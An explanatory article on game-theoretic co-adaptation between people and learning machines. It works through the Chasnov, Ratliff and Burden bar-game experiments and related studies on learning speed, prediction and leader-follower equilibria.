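# Machine Learning Agents in Co-adaptation Games with People

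## A game in which a person and a machine both learn

A co-adaptation game is a repeated interaction in which a person and a machine each keep adjusting to the other, and the result for each depends on what both do. Examples include an exoskeleton that retunes its push while the wearer changes gait, and a brain-computer interface that revises its reading of neural signals while the user practises producing clearer ones. The study of these games takes its concepts from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The machines use machine learning, in which an algorithm changes its behaviour in response to data.

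Engineers who build such devices want to know what behavior the person and machine will settle into, which depends on more than their goals. The same person with the same goal can develop different habits with machines that differ only in how they learn. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) proposed one model of this process in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which a person partly adapts to a robot while learning what the robot can do. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) objected that such models assume how individuals adapt without testing it. They ran their own test at the University of Washington, using a game small enough to solve on paper.

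### The bar game

A participant opens a web page, sees a black bar and reads an instruction to keep it as small as possible. Moving the cursor left or right changes the bar's height. A hidden number set by a computer program also changes the height. In nearly every trial, the program ties this number to what the cursor does. The bar may therefore grow or shrink even while the participant holds the mouse still. Each trial lasts 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the experiment.

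*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a closely related task to tuning a radio, where the listener turns the dial, listens to the static, and turns it again. In the bar game, it is as if the station also drifts in response to how the listener turns the dial.

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited on Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Nobody took part in more than one. The screen looked the same in all three experiments, and only the program differed. In the first, the program adjusted the hidden number during a trial. In the second, it estimated from pairs of trials how the person's action varied with its own. In the third, it revised the rule linking the hidden number to the cursor. The team collected the data in 2020, posted a preprint in May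 2023, and published the journal version under the same title in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025 (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025).

Each trial began with the cursor at a random position. In the first experiment the software also swapped left and right at random, so remembering a good spot from the previous trial helped little. The bar's height showed the square root of the score the researchers were tracking, which made differences between small scores easier to see.

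Every participant received two dollars for 10 to 14 minutes, however small they kept the bar, so the instruction was their only reason to try. Most seem to have tried. On a standard workload questionnaire, the median participant rated their own performance −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). That figure pools the three experiments with repeats that used different formulas. One participant commented that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still".

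The artificial goal is a bigger concern than the fixed pay. The researchers assigned participants something to minimise, so they could calculate what each participant ought to do and compare it with what the participant did. People who are minimising their own fatigue, or spending their own money, may match such calculations less closely.

### Actions, costs, policies and learning rules

An action is a single move or setting. In the bar game, the person's action is the cursor position, h, which runs from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right edge. The machine's action is the hidden number, m. A player's cost is the number that player tries to make small. Economists more often speak of a payoff or reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The person's cost sets the height of the bar. The machine has its own cost, which the person never sees.

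A policy is a rule that sets a player's action as a function of the other player's action, or of everything that has happened so far. "Always play −0.2" is a policy, and so is "copy the cursor" (m = h). A learning rule determines how a player changes its action or policy in response to results. The best-known learning rule in machine learning is gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the cost falls and takes a small step that way.

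Policies and learning rules are easy to confuse because both make the machine respond to the person. An ordinary thermostat has a policy, which is to turn the heating on when the room gets cold enough. If it also changes its switching temperature after residents have overridden it for a week, it has a learning rule as well.

### The two cost functions

Chasnov and colleagues published both formulas. The person's cost is

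c_H(h, m) = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

and the machine's is

c_M(h, m) = m²/2 + h² − hm.

Both costs depend on h and m, so neither player fully controls its own cost. The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when the cursor is at 0.1 and the hidden number is 0.7. This pair, (0.1, 0.7), is the person's ideal point. The machine's ideal point is (0, 0), where its cost is also zero.

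The machine's formula can be rearranged as (m − h)²/2 + h²/2. The first term grows with the gap between the hidden number and the cursor, and the machine can always close that gap. The second term grows with the distance between the cursor and the centre of the window. Only the person moves the cursor, so the machine can lower this part of its cost only by influencing what the person does.

Chasnov and colleagues worked backwards to get the person's formula, so it has no such simple explanation. They decided where they wanted the ideal points and the possible outcomes of the game to lie, then solved for coefficients that would put them there. They wanted to keep the candidate outcomes well apart so that they could tell from the data which of them people had reached.

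The game also depends on what each player can observe. In his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) notes that neither player has any information about the other's cost and that the person never observes the machine's action. The machine receives the cursor position, while the person sees only a single bar whose height depends on both actions.

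### Shared, opposed and partly conflicting goals

Games differ in how the players' goals relate. When the goals are shared, whatever helps one player helps the other. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) makes this assumption in its model of devices that turn body movements into commands, where the user and the interface both adapt towards more efficient control. When the goals are opposed, as in chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Most dealings between people fall between these two cases, in what game theorists call general-sum games. The bar game is general-sum, a choice Chasnov made to reflect the mix of cooperation and competition in real situations.

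In these games, the person's and the machine's goals are misaligned when their costs are lowest at different points. In the bar game, the person's cost is lowest at (0.1, 0.7) and the machine's at (0, 0), the middle of the window, so their goals are misaligned. The machine's goal is a formula that three engineers wrote, and "misaligned" here does not mean that the machine is malicious or has plans.

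Because the players are misaligned in this sense, they cannot both have their ideal at the same time. The machine's cost is 0.185 at the person's ideal point, and the person's cost is 0.096 at the machine's ideal point. These costs, like all the others worked out below, follow from the published functions.

Two players can still agree on a lot when their costs are lowest at different points. The definition gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't measure how much each player would lose if the other succeeded.

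### Best responses and the Nash point

A best response is the action that gives a player the lowest cost, given what the other player does. To find the person's, hold m still and ask how c_H changes as the cursor moves. The rate of change, or derivative, is h − m/3 + 2/15. At the bottom of a smooth curve the rate of change is zero, so the best cursor position is

h = m/3 − 2/15.

The second derivative is 1, which is positive, so the curve bends upwards and this is a true low point. The same steps for the machine, with h held still, give a derivative of m − h and a best response of

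m = h.

The machine's best response is to match whatever the person does. When the hidden number moves, the person's best cursor position moves only a third as far.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing their own action alone. Each action is a best response to the other, so both equations must hold. Substituting m = h into the first gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so 2h/3 = −2/15 and h = −0.2. Since m = h, the Nash equilibrium is (−0.2, −0.2), where the person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.02.

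The definition is met when the cursor and the hidden number are both at −0.2. With the hidden number at −0.2, the person's cost is 0.144 + (h + 0.2)²/2, which increases if the cursor moves away from −0.2. With the cursor at −0.2, the machine's cost is 0.02 + (m + 0.2)²/2, which increases if the hidden number moves away from −0.2.

| Point (h, m) | Person's cost (computed) | Machine's cost (computed) |
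|---|---|---|
| Person's ideal (0.1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.185 |
| Machine's ideal (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash point (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.02 |

A Nash equilibrium need not be a fair compromise, or even a sensible one, though people new to the idea often assume it is. In the bar game, both players would have lower costs at (0, 0) than at the Nash point, even though the person's ideal lies elsewhere. But neither can get there alone. If the person moves the cursor to 0 while the hidden number stays at −0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.164. If only the machine moves to 0, its cost doubles to 0.04.

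Experiments with physical effort suggest that people do get stuck this way. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* describes movement games in which the cost was the energy a player had to spend. Two players who knew of each other only through that cost mostly settled at the Nash equilibrium, whereas the cooperative solution dominated in the one-player version. One person can move both parts together, but two strangers who feel only their own effort have no obvious way to do so. Because both players in each pair were human, the result supports the Nash equilibrium as a prediction about people but does not show what they do with a machine.

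Robotics researchers have looked for the same kind of equilibrium in devices that assist movement. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimated each person's cost function while the two worked together, and 20 people took part in an experiment on what the study calls an "apparent Nash equilibrium". For a representative participant, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds. The person's true cost function is unknown in that study, but researchers wrote the one used in the bar game, so they can calculate the Nash equilibrium exactly before anyone plays.

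### Why a learning partner differs from a fixed environment

If the hidden number stays at −0.2, the bar game becomes an ordinary search. The cost has a single, fixed minimum at a cursor position of −0.2, which a person can find by trying a few positions. The first experiment included trials of this kind, and the preprint reports no significant difference between the participants' average position and −0.2 (P = 0.20). With 20 participants, this doesn't establish that there was no difference, but it does suggest that people can use the bar to guide the cursor. These trials don't show two learners finding a Nash equilibrium, because only the person was learning.

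When the machine adjusts too, the bowl moves, so the person's best cursor position keeps changing. Suppose the hidden number starts at 0.2. The best position is then about −0.067. If the person goes there and the machine matches it, the best position becomes about −0.156. If they both do this again, it moves to −0.185, and after another round to −0.195.

In this example, each round cuts the distance to the Nash point to a third of what it was, so the two learners converge on (−0.2, −0.2). If a single learner that keeps improving its decisions settles, it settles at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, point out that no similar guarantee holds when one learner's objective depends on another's decisions. Learners in such games can circle one another indefinitely. Chasnov selected the cost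 coefficients in the bar game to give stable outcomes. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but it means the game does not show how often people and machines settle outside the laboratory.

Some evidence that people learn differently when the other side can adjust comes from the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand over and the other decides how much to give back. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, cites earlier studies in which learning curves differed between games with a live partner and games against an algorithm with a fixed strategy. The difference points to more learning against the algorithm. But the live partners were people and the fixed ones were programs, so part of the difference may come from how people feel about playing a computer.

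The target moves, and the person's own action helps decide where it goes, so the immediate change in the bar can be a poor guide to whether a move was good. Suppose a pair is at the Nash point and the person nudges the cursor from −0.2 to −0.1. The cost immediately rises from 0.144 to 0.149, and the bar grows a little. In a fixed environment, it would make sense to move back. But if the person waits and the machine matches the new position, the cost drops to 0.116, well below its original value. The nudge therefore lowers the cost only if the hidden number follows it.

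This is consistent with the claim that neither player gains by being the only one to leave the Nash point, because that claim assumes the other player's action stays fixed. A person who has noticed that the hidden number follows the cursor is instead looking for the cursor position that gives the smallest bar after the machine has replied.

Game theorists call a player in that position the leader. The leader chooses an action knowing that the other player, the follower, will answer with a best response. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the textbook version, the leader moves first. In the bar game, both actions can change many times a second, so leadership can't come from the order of play. A participant can lead only if the machine responds soon enough for the participant to connect the response with the movement that caused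 it, and that depends on how fast the machine learns.

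## How learning speed and prediction decide who leads

### Seven speeds of learning

In Experiment 1 of the bar game, Chasnov and colleagues changed how fast the machine learned and left the rest of the game alone. Sixty times a second, the program revised the hidden number by gradient descent:

m⁺ = m − α ∂c_M/∂m.

Here m⁺ is the next value of the hidden number, and ∂c_M/∂m is the rate at which the machine's cost changes when the hidden number moves and the cursor stays still. The adaptation rate, α, sets the size of the step. For the machine's cost function the derivative is m − h, so the rule simplifies to

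m⁺ = (1 − α)m + αh.

At each step the hidden number covers a fraction α of its distance from the cursor.

The team tested seven rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each participant played at every rate twice, in random order. If the cursor stays still, the machine covers half the distance to it in about 3.8 seconds at a rate of 0.003, 0.4 seconds at 0.03, and about a thirtieth of a second at 0.3. At a rate of 1, the hidden number jumps to the cursor's position at the next step, so the machine copies the person (m = h).

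With a learning rate of 0, the formula would leave the hidden number wherever it started, so the experimenters fixed it at −0.2, its value at the Nash point. The slowest machine that did learn had a rate of 0.003.

### What changes when the machine copies the person

Once m = h, the person's cost depends only on the cursor. Replacing m with h in the person's cost function gives

c_H(h, h) = 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125.

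The derivative, 4h/5 − 4/25, is zero at h = 0.2. The hidden number is then also 0.2, and (0.2, 0.2) is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The person's cost there is 0.08, compared with 0.144 at the Nash point.

The machine's cost is 0.02 at both points because of where the designers put them. When the machine copies the person, its cost is h²/2, which is the same at −0.2 and 0.2. Followers in other games may gain or lose.

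The person at (0.2, 0.2) is not playing a Nash best response and has a reason to stay there only because the machine reacts. If the hidden number stayed at 0.2, moving the cursor to about −0.067 would cut the person's cost to 0.044. But a machine that copies the cursor would move the hidden number there too, and the cost would rise to 0.108.

This is hard to see when the machine learns slowly. In the earlier example of a nudge from −0.2 to −0.1 at the Nash point, a learning rate of 0.003 means the bar takes about 0.9 seconds to return to its original height and several more seconds to show most of the improvement. Someone who expects a response within half a second will conclude that the move was a mistake. At a rate of 0.1, the bar is shorter than it was originally after two steps, or a thirtieth of a second, so the person sees only the improvement.

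A participant who waited long enough at each cursor position could in principle lead even the slow machine. After ten seconds at one position, the hidden number has covered more than 80% of the distance. But a 40-second trial allows only four such tests.

### What the participants did

As the learning rate increased from slowest to fastest, participants' typical positions moved from the Nash point to the human-led Stackelberg point. When the hidden number stayed fixed, people settled near −0.2, and their average position differed clearly from 0.2 (t = −26.9). When the machine copied the cursor, their average differed clearly from −0.2 (t = 21.2) but not significantly from 0.2 (P = 0.49). The effect size for the comparison with 0.2 was only −0.1, which is better evidence than the P value that the average was close to 0.2.

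The shift also rules out the possibility that people, like the machine, used gradient descent on their own action while treating the other's action as fixed. If they had, the pair could settle only where both best-response equations hold. Neither equation contains the adaptation rate, so changing it would alter the path and the time taken, but the pair would still settle at (−0.2, −0.2) as long as the machine learned at all. To reach 0.2, people must have responded to the whole effect of moving the cursor, including the machine's reply. At the Nash point, the derivative of the cost is zero if the hidden number stays fixed. If the hidden number follows, the derivative is −0.32, so moving right lowers the cost.

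A person doesn't need much insight to produce this result, because trial and error at a slower pace than the machine's is enough. Chasnov and colleagues showed this by simulating a person who nudges the cursor, waits while the machine takes some number of steps, compares the costs, and then moves in the better direction. The simulated person knows nothing about the machine's formula, yet goes from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point as α increases. The simulation doesn't show whether participants actually searched this way, and the researchers didn't ask them.

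The team also repeated the experiment with non-quadratic cost functions. Here, the machine's best reply was to move the hidden number in the opposite direction, by about 0.29 for each unit of cursor movement. Participants' positions again shifted from the Nash point to the human-led Stackelberg point, so the effect does not depend on the machine imitating the participant.

### More information can make leading harder

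Isa and colleagues ran a larger follow-up that replaced the bar with a circle and tested five adaptation rates. They recruited 30 participants for each of three versions, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Faster machines again moved people from the Nash point towards the Stackelberg point. As the machine adapted faster, participants' costs fell and its own stayed roughly constant. In a poster, Isa (2024) reported the same shift between two simulated players, one adjusting 64 numbers and the other 128.

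Another 30 participants saw a different display, with a seven-by-seven grid of shaded dots around the cursor. Lighter dots marked positions of lower cost. Although people could now see which direction was better without moving, outcomes shifted back towards the Nash point, which was the worse outcome for the person.

The likely reason is that the program calculated the shading with the machine's current action held fixed, so a light dot marked a position that would be good if the machine did not react. Someone who heads for the lightest dot is doing gradient descent on that basis, which leads to the Nash point. The grid was accurate at every moment but was a poor guide to the final cost.

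The difference in sampling rate could also explain the shift. The experiment with the plain circle took 60 samples a second, and the one with the grid took 24. If the program updated the machine once per sample, as the published algorithm indicates, the same α made the machine two and a half times slower in real time in the grid experiment. A slower machine would also push people towards Nash, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shift came from the dots.

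### The faster learner becomes the follower

Making the machine faster gives the lead to the person. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* Strategic classification is the study of algorithms that sort people who change their behaviour to get a better outcome, such as loan applicants who open credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work had assumed that the organisation running the algorithm leads and everyone else responds.

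One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, and the filter's owner leads. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer gains little from beating the current filter, because retrained versions will be running for most of the week. The spammer should therefore choose the email that does best after the filter has adjusted, which makes the spammer the leader.

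The argument works for any two learners with very different speeds. The faster player can get close to its best response before the slower player moves again, so the slower player faces a leader's problem. Zrnic and colleagues proved that learning converges to one Stackelberg equilibrium or the other depending on who updates more often. Their proofs require a large gap between the two speeds and assume that the organisation can measure how fast people adapt and set its own speed accordingly.

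Zrnic and colleagues also found that both the organisation and the people can prefer the outcome in which the people lead. They proved this for logistic regression, a standard method of estimating the probability that a case belongs to a category, when people want as high a predicted score as possible.

Slowness alone does not make a player the leader. In the bar game, the slow machine always calculated its step as if the cursor would stay still, so it made no use of the person's reply. Had it judged each value of the hidden number by the cost after the person had responded, it could have led. Putting the person's best response, h = m/3 − 2/15, into the machine's cost function gives

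5m²/18 + 2m/45 + 4/225,

which is lowest at m = −0.08, with the cursor at −0.16. The machine's cost there is 0.016, a little below its cost at the Nash point. The person's cost is 0.108, so the person gains too. Experiment 1 never tested this half of the theory, because no machine in it was both slow and able to take the person's response into account.

When two learners adapt at similar speeds, neither can assume the other has finished adapting. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design economic and social policies, explains that when a planner sets rules for people who are also learning, the rules at any moment suit the way people used to behave, and learning can become unstable. One remedy is to let the players adapt quickly within each round and revise the rules slowly across many rounds, so that the players again adapt faster than the rules change.

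### Two people at similar speeds

Two people learning the same physical task, as in the movement games mentioned earlier, are a natural example of learners with similar speeds. For *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert seated pairs of people side by side, each holding the handle of a robotic device. Players pushed the handle forward to touch a wide bar while a simulated spring resisted them. The stiffness of each player's spring depended on both players' left-right positions.

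The experimenters based these stiffnesses on the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two prisoners each get three years if both stay loyal and seven if both betray the other. If only one betrays, the traitor goes free and the other gets ten years. In the movement game, one end of the bar stood for loyalty and the other for betrayal, and the years in prison set the resistance to the push. The players had to find out by pushing which end was easier.

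Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, with the two ends assigned at random for each set. All eight pairs strongly tended towards the Nash outcome, in which both players betray. Eight other people played the same game alone with one handle in each hand, and all eight strongly preferred the loyal outcome. Everyone began each set at about chance level, so the difference arose through learning.

These results fit the idea that two people who adapt at similar speeds end up at a Nash equilibrium, but they are weak evidence about speed because the experiment did not vary how fast anyone learned. The prisoner's dilemma also gives a leader no advantage. Betrayal shortens a prisoner's sentence by three years whatever the other does, so a follower always betrays, and the leader's best choice is to betray as well. The Stackelberg and Nash outcomes are therefore the same, and even a player with a very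 fast partner should end up at that outcome.

In a second game, players pulled a virtual weight from two directions, and each saw its position along only one line. Pairs tended to pull in their own directions, as the Nash equilibrium predicts, while individuals using both hands tended to pull along the shared diagonal. Only four pairs and four individuals took part, and some differed greatly from the average.

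### A machine that estimates the person's response

In Experiment 1 the machine reacted to where the cursor was. In Experiment 2, Chasnov and colleagues gave it a way to predict where the cursor would go. During each 20-second trial the machine kept to a fixed policy,

m = L_M h + ℓ_M,

where the slope L_M sets how strongly the hidden number responds to the cursor and ℓ_M is a constant. The machine learned only between trials.

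Trials came in pairs. In the second trial of each pair, the program kept the slope and added a small amount, δ, to the constant. It then took the median cursor position and hidden number from each trial and divided the change in one by the change in the other:

L_H = (h′ − h)/(m′ − m).

This ratio is the machine's conjecture, its estimate of how far the person's action moves when its own action moves by one unit.

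Suppose the machine begins by copying the cursor, so L_M = 1. In the first trial, a person who finds the smallest bar puts both the cursor and the hidden number at 0.2. If δ is 0.1, the best cursor position in the second trial is about 0.183, which puts the hidden number at 0.283. The cursor has moved by −0.0167 and the hidden number by 0.0833. Dividing the first change by the second gives a slope of −0.2.

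The minus sign is surprising because the person's best response to a fixed hidden number has a slope of +1/3. The difference comes from the machine's policy. The person wants the hidden number to be 0.7, but can raise it only by dragging the cursor further right than they would otherwise want. When the program adds 0.1 without any extra dragging, the person can move the cursor back to the left.

The machine next works out its best response to this conjecture. It minimises its own cost on the assumption that the cursor moves by L_H for every unit the hidden number moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives

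(m − h) + L_H(2h − m) = 0.

Solving for m gives a policy whose slope is

L_M⁺ = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H).

With L_H = 0, the machine assumes that the person will not react, and the new slope is 1, the same as in the copying policy it started with. With L_H = −0.2, the slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.167. The machine then moves the hidden number further than the cursor, because it estimates that a higher hidden number will make the person move back towards the centre of the window, where the machine's cost is lower.

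A person who again finds the smallest bar moves right to about 0.244 instead of retreating, because each bit of cursor movement now raises the hidden number by more than before. The estimate of −0.2 was correct for a machine with a slope of 1, but changing the slope changes the person's best position. The machine's cost rises from 0.02 to 0.031. If the person had kept to the old response, the new policy would have lowered the cost to 0.0195.

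### When both predictions are right

The program then repeats the procedure. If people respond optimally, the estimated slope of their response becomes more negative each time, and the machine's slope goes from 1 to 1.167, 1.257, 1.303 and 1.327. The machine's slope approaches (√41 − 1)/4, or about 1.351, and each round roughly halves the remaining distance. The person's slope approaches −0.54.

At the limit, the game is at a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. This is a pair of actions and policies in which each player correctly conjectures the other's policy and has the best policy given that conjecture. Chasnov and colleagues trace the idea to a 1924 book by the economist Arthur Bowley. The bar game has two such equilibria, but the machine's updating is stable only at the one near (0.276, 0.373).

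| Outcome (h, m) | Person's cost (computed) | Machine's cost (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg (−0.16, −0.08) | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Human-led Stackelberg (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |

Moving from the human-led Stackelberg point to the point with consistent conjectures lowers the person's cost by a quarter and more than doubles the machine's. Better prediction has made the machine worse off. Each of its updates was correct for the problem it was solving, but that problem left out how the machine's policy affects the person's choice of policy.

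Over ten rounds, participants' typical positions shifted as predicted, from the human-led Stackelberg point towards the one with consistent conjectures, though on average they did not quite reach it. The shift improved the person's outcome and worsened the machine's. In the main text, Chasnov and colleagues describe it as significant in policies but not in actions, but their detailed tests are more informative. By the last round, the slopes differed significantly from the Stackelberg values but not from the predicted ones. The actions differed from both the Stackelberg point and the predicted point (P = 0.02 for the latter).

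The machine's estimates of people's slopes did not differ significantly from the theory's predictions in any round. Chasnov and colleagues take this to suggest that both humans and machines had formed consistent conjectures. The machine did, because its program calculated a conjecture and used it, but it's doubtful that the people did. The machine's policy was fixed within each trial, so each cursor position always gave the same bar height, and the participant only had to find the smallest bar. Doing that would produce the predicted slopes even if the participant didn't suspect that the machine was reacting.

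The same is true of the copying machine in Experiment 1. The bar game shows where people end up but not how far ahead they are thinking, because trial and error leads to the same place.

### Three depths of learning

To separate trial and error from prediction, researchers need a game in which the two lead to different choices. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, uses one designed for this, with two players, two actions each and 100 rounds. An opponent can exploit a player whose choices follow a pattern, so the Nash equilibrium is mixed, meaning each player picks at random with particular probabilities.

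Both players earn the same on average at this equilibrium, but Player 1 chooses the action that can pay 100 points, the highest possible payoff, two-thirds of the time, while Player 2 chooses its own 100-point action only a third of the time. Player 2 therefore has to resist the more tempting action, which is difficult when learning from reward alone.

The researchers compared three formulas for how a player might learn:

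- Reward-based learning repeats actions that have paid well. It keeps no record of the opponent at all.
- Fictitious play counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, assumes that these frequencies will continue, and chooses the best response to them.
- The influence model starts from the same counts and then adjusts them for the effect of the player's own past choices, on the assumption that the opponent is learning too.

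Only the influence model includes anything like a leader's knowledge that the other player will respond. In the bar game, a person using fictitious play would estimate the hidden number and move the cursor to the best position for it. If the machine does the same, this leads to the Nash point.

Griessinger and colleagues first let programs play each other. When both used the same formula, the program in Player 1's role earned more. The program in Player 2's role earned more only if its formula was much more sophisticated. Player 1's advantage did not appear in matching pennies, a standard game in which the two roles are symmetric, so it came from the structure of the payoffs.

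### People against people, and people against programs

Sixty-four people at the University of Lyon then played two blocks of 100 rounds, with a different human opponent in each block. They could see the full table of payoffs and earned money for their points. Player 1s won more, and only 15% of Player 2s beat their opponent. Player 2s chose the tempting action 48% of the time in the first block and 45% in the second, well above the equilibrium share of a third.

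The influence model best described most participants' choices. One of the simpler formulas was a better fit for nearly a third of participants, and reward-based learning was the best fit for fewer than 10%. So people often take some account of their own effect on an opponent, though they vary a lot. A good fit shows that someone's choices resembled what the formula would produce, but it doesn't establish what the person was thinking.

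Player 2s whose choices fitted a more sophisticated learning formula played closer to the equilibrium (r = −0.65 between sophistication and distance from it) and lost to their opponents by less. They mainly stopped Player 1 from profiting and did not earn significantly more points themselves.

In the human-machine experiment, 76 people at the University of Trento played one block against a program using fictitious play and another against a program using the influence model. The researchers told participants that their opponent was an algorithm that would adapt to their choices. To make the programs learn roughly as people do, the researchers set the programs' parameters to the average values fitted to people in the Lyon experiment.

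Player 1s earned more against the program using fictitious play than against the one using the influence model. Player 2s' earnings did not differ detectably between the two programs. Player 2s were more likely to show the same depth of learning in both blocks (84%, compared with 57% of Player 1s). People in each role did about as well against the programs as the Lyon participants had done against each other.

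This complicates the rule that the better predictor leads. Griessinger and colleagues call Player 1 the leader because Player 1 has more influence over the other player's choices, and that influence comes mainly from the payoffs. Their leader also adapts to the follower, whereas a Stackelberg leader picks an action and lets the follower adapt. A person in a weak role can predict well and still gain little, as the predicting machine did in the bar game.

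Reasoning ability explained only part of the variation. Among Player 1s, deeper learners scored higher on tests of reasoning and planning in the first block, but there was no such relationship among Player 2s. Depth of learning in the repeated game also did not match how well people reasoned in one-off games without feedback, so learning to anticipate an opponent may be a different skill from working out what a stranger will do.

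### "I think that you think"

If the machine predicts the person's response, the person can predict that prediction, the machine can allow for that in turn, and there seems to be no natural place to stop. Game theorists have worried about this infinite regress since at least the 1960s. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who reasoned at the machine's level could reduce its advantage, but that the machine could then go up another level. They did not observe this escalation, and suggest this may be because people and machines both have limited computing resources.

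With the conjectures in Experiment 2, each extra round of prediction changes the machine's slope by about half as much as the one before. After four rounds the slope is within 0.024 of its final value, a difference that would be hard to detect in a person's mouse movements. In this game, a player who could reason through a hundred levels would therefore behave almost exactly like one who stopped at five. The machine also has little reason to add rounds, since its cost increases as it does so. It does much better in Experiment 3, where it chooses its policy according to how the person's choice will change.

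People reach their limits well before that. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* reports that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about others depends heavily on the game's complexity. The bar game is simple to play, but participants have almost no information for reasoning about the machine because they can't see its cost or its action.

Detecting a pattern takes time as well. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes experiments by Brockbank and colleagues in which people played against computers that followed sequential rules. People varied widely in which rules they could exploit, and they typically needed tens of rounds to gain a visible advantage. In Experiment 2 of the bar game, the machine changed the slope every two trials, or 40 seconds.

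## Steering a person through the machine's policy

A machine can predict a person's response correctly and still gain very little if it can only choose a number. In the bar game, the machine's cost is 0.02 at the Nash point. If it fixes the hidden number at −0.08 and lets the person respond, it can lower its cost only to 0.016. If it instead commits to a rule that links the hidden number to the cursor, it can reduce its cost to zero.

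### Why a rule can do more than a number

When the hidden number m stays fixed, the person's best cursor position is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine can reach any point on this line by choosing m, but its ideal point, (0, 0), isn't on the line. If it holds m at 0, the person moves the cursor to about −0.133, where the machine's cost is 0.018.

The person moves left because, near (0, 0), each unit the cursor moves right adds 2/15 (about 0.133) to their cost. Raising the hidden number by one unit would cut their cost by 22/75 (about 0.293). Suppose the hidden number now rises by 5/11 for every unit the cursor moves right. That rise cuts the person's cost by 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15, which exactly offsets the cost of the movement. Moving left no longer helps either, because the hidden number falls and adds back the cost that the movement removes. The centre of the window is now the best place for the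 cursor.

The hidden number ends up at 0 whether the machine fixes it there or uses the rule. The rule steers the person through what would happen if they moved. Similarly, an employer may pay two salespeople the same amount in a given month, one on salary and the other on commission, but only the one on commission would have earned less by selling less.

### Deriving the slope

Let the machine's policy be m = Lh, a straight line through its ideal point. Only the slope, L, is left to choose. Replacing m with Lh in the person's cost function gives

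c_H(h, Lh) = (1/2 − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125.

The coefficient of h² is positive for every value of L, so there is always exactly one best cursor position. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75).

With a slope of 1 the machine copies the cursor, and the formula gives h = 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg point. With a slope of 0 it gives −0.133, the person's response to a hidden number fixed at 0. The best position is h = 0 when 22L = 10, so L = 5/11, or about 0.455. At that slope the linear term in the person's cost disappears, leaving

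c_H = 48h²/121 + 12/125.

This is lowest at h = 0. The hidden number is then also 0, so the machine's cost is 0 and the person's is 0.096.

This outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to the policy that minimizes its own cost, given that the follower will choose its best action under that policy. (The formal definition in Chasnov's thesis has the follower's cost where the leader's belongs, but the derivation uses the leader's cost.) If the leader has enough influence over the follower's cost, the equilibrium is the leader's ideal point.

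A machine using a straight-line policy can steer the person to its ideal point only if small changes in the hidden number affect the person's cost near that point. At about (0.3, 0.843) they don't, because the hidden number already has the value that suits the person best for that cursor position. If the machine's ideal point were there, no slope could remove the person's incentive to move the cursor.

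The machine must also keep to its policy when deviating would lower its cost. With the cursor at 0.2, the machine's best response is 0.2, but the policy sets the hidden number at 0.091, which gives a cost of 0.026 instead of 0.020. If the machine kept switching to its best response, it would end up copying the cursor, and the person would lead again. A human leader might be tempted to make exceptions to such a policy, but a program can follow it indefinitely.

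### Finding the slope by experiment

The derivation of 5/11 uses the person's cost function, which the machine in Experiment 3 did not have. Chasnov and colleagues programmed it to search for a better slope by measuring its own cost. Each of the 20 participants played ten pairs of 20-second trials. The machine began by copying the cursor, with L = 1.

In the second trial of each pair, the machine increased the slope by a small amount, Δ. It then compared its median cost in the first trial, c, with its median cost in the second, c′:

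gradient ≈ (c′ − c)/Δ.

This estimates how quickly the machine's cost changes as the slope changes. The machine then updated the slope by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 2:

L⁺ = L − 2 × gradient.

In Experiment 2, the machine estimated the person's response to one policy and wrongly treated it as fixed under the next. Experiment 3 avoids this mistake by giving the person time to adjust to each slope while the machine records its cost, so the measured difference in cost includes the effect of the person's change of behaviour. The machine needs no model of the person and uses the cursor position only to carry out its policy and calculate its cost.

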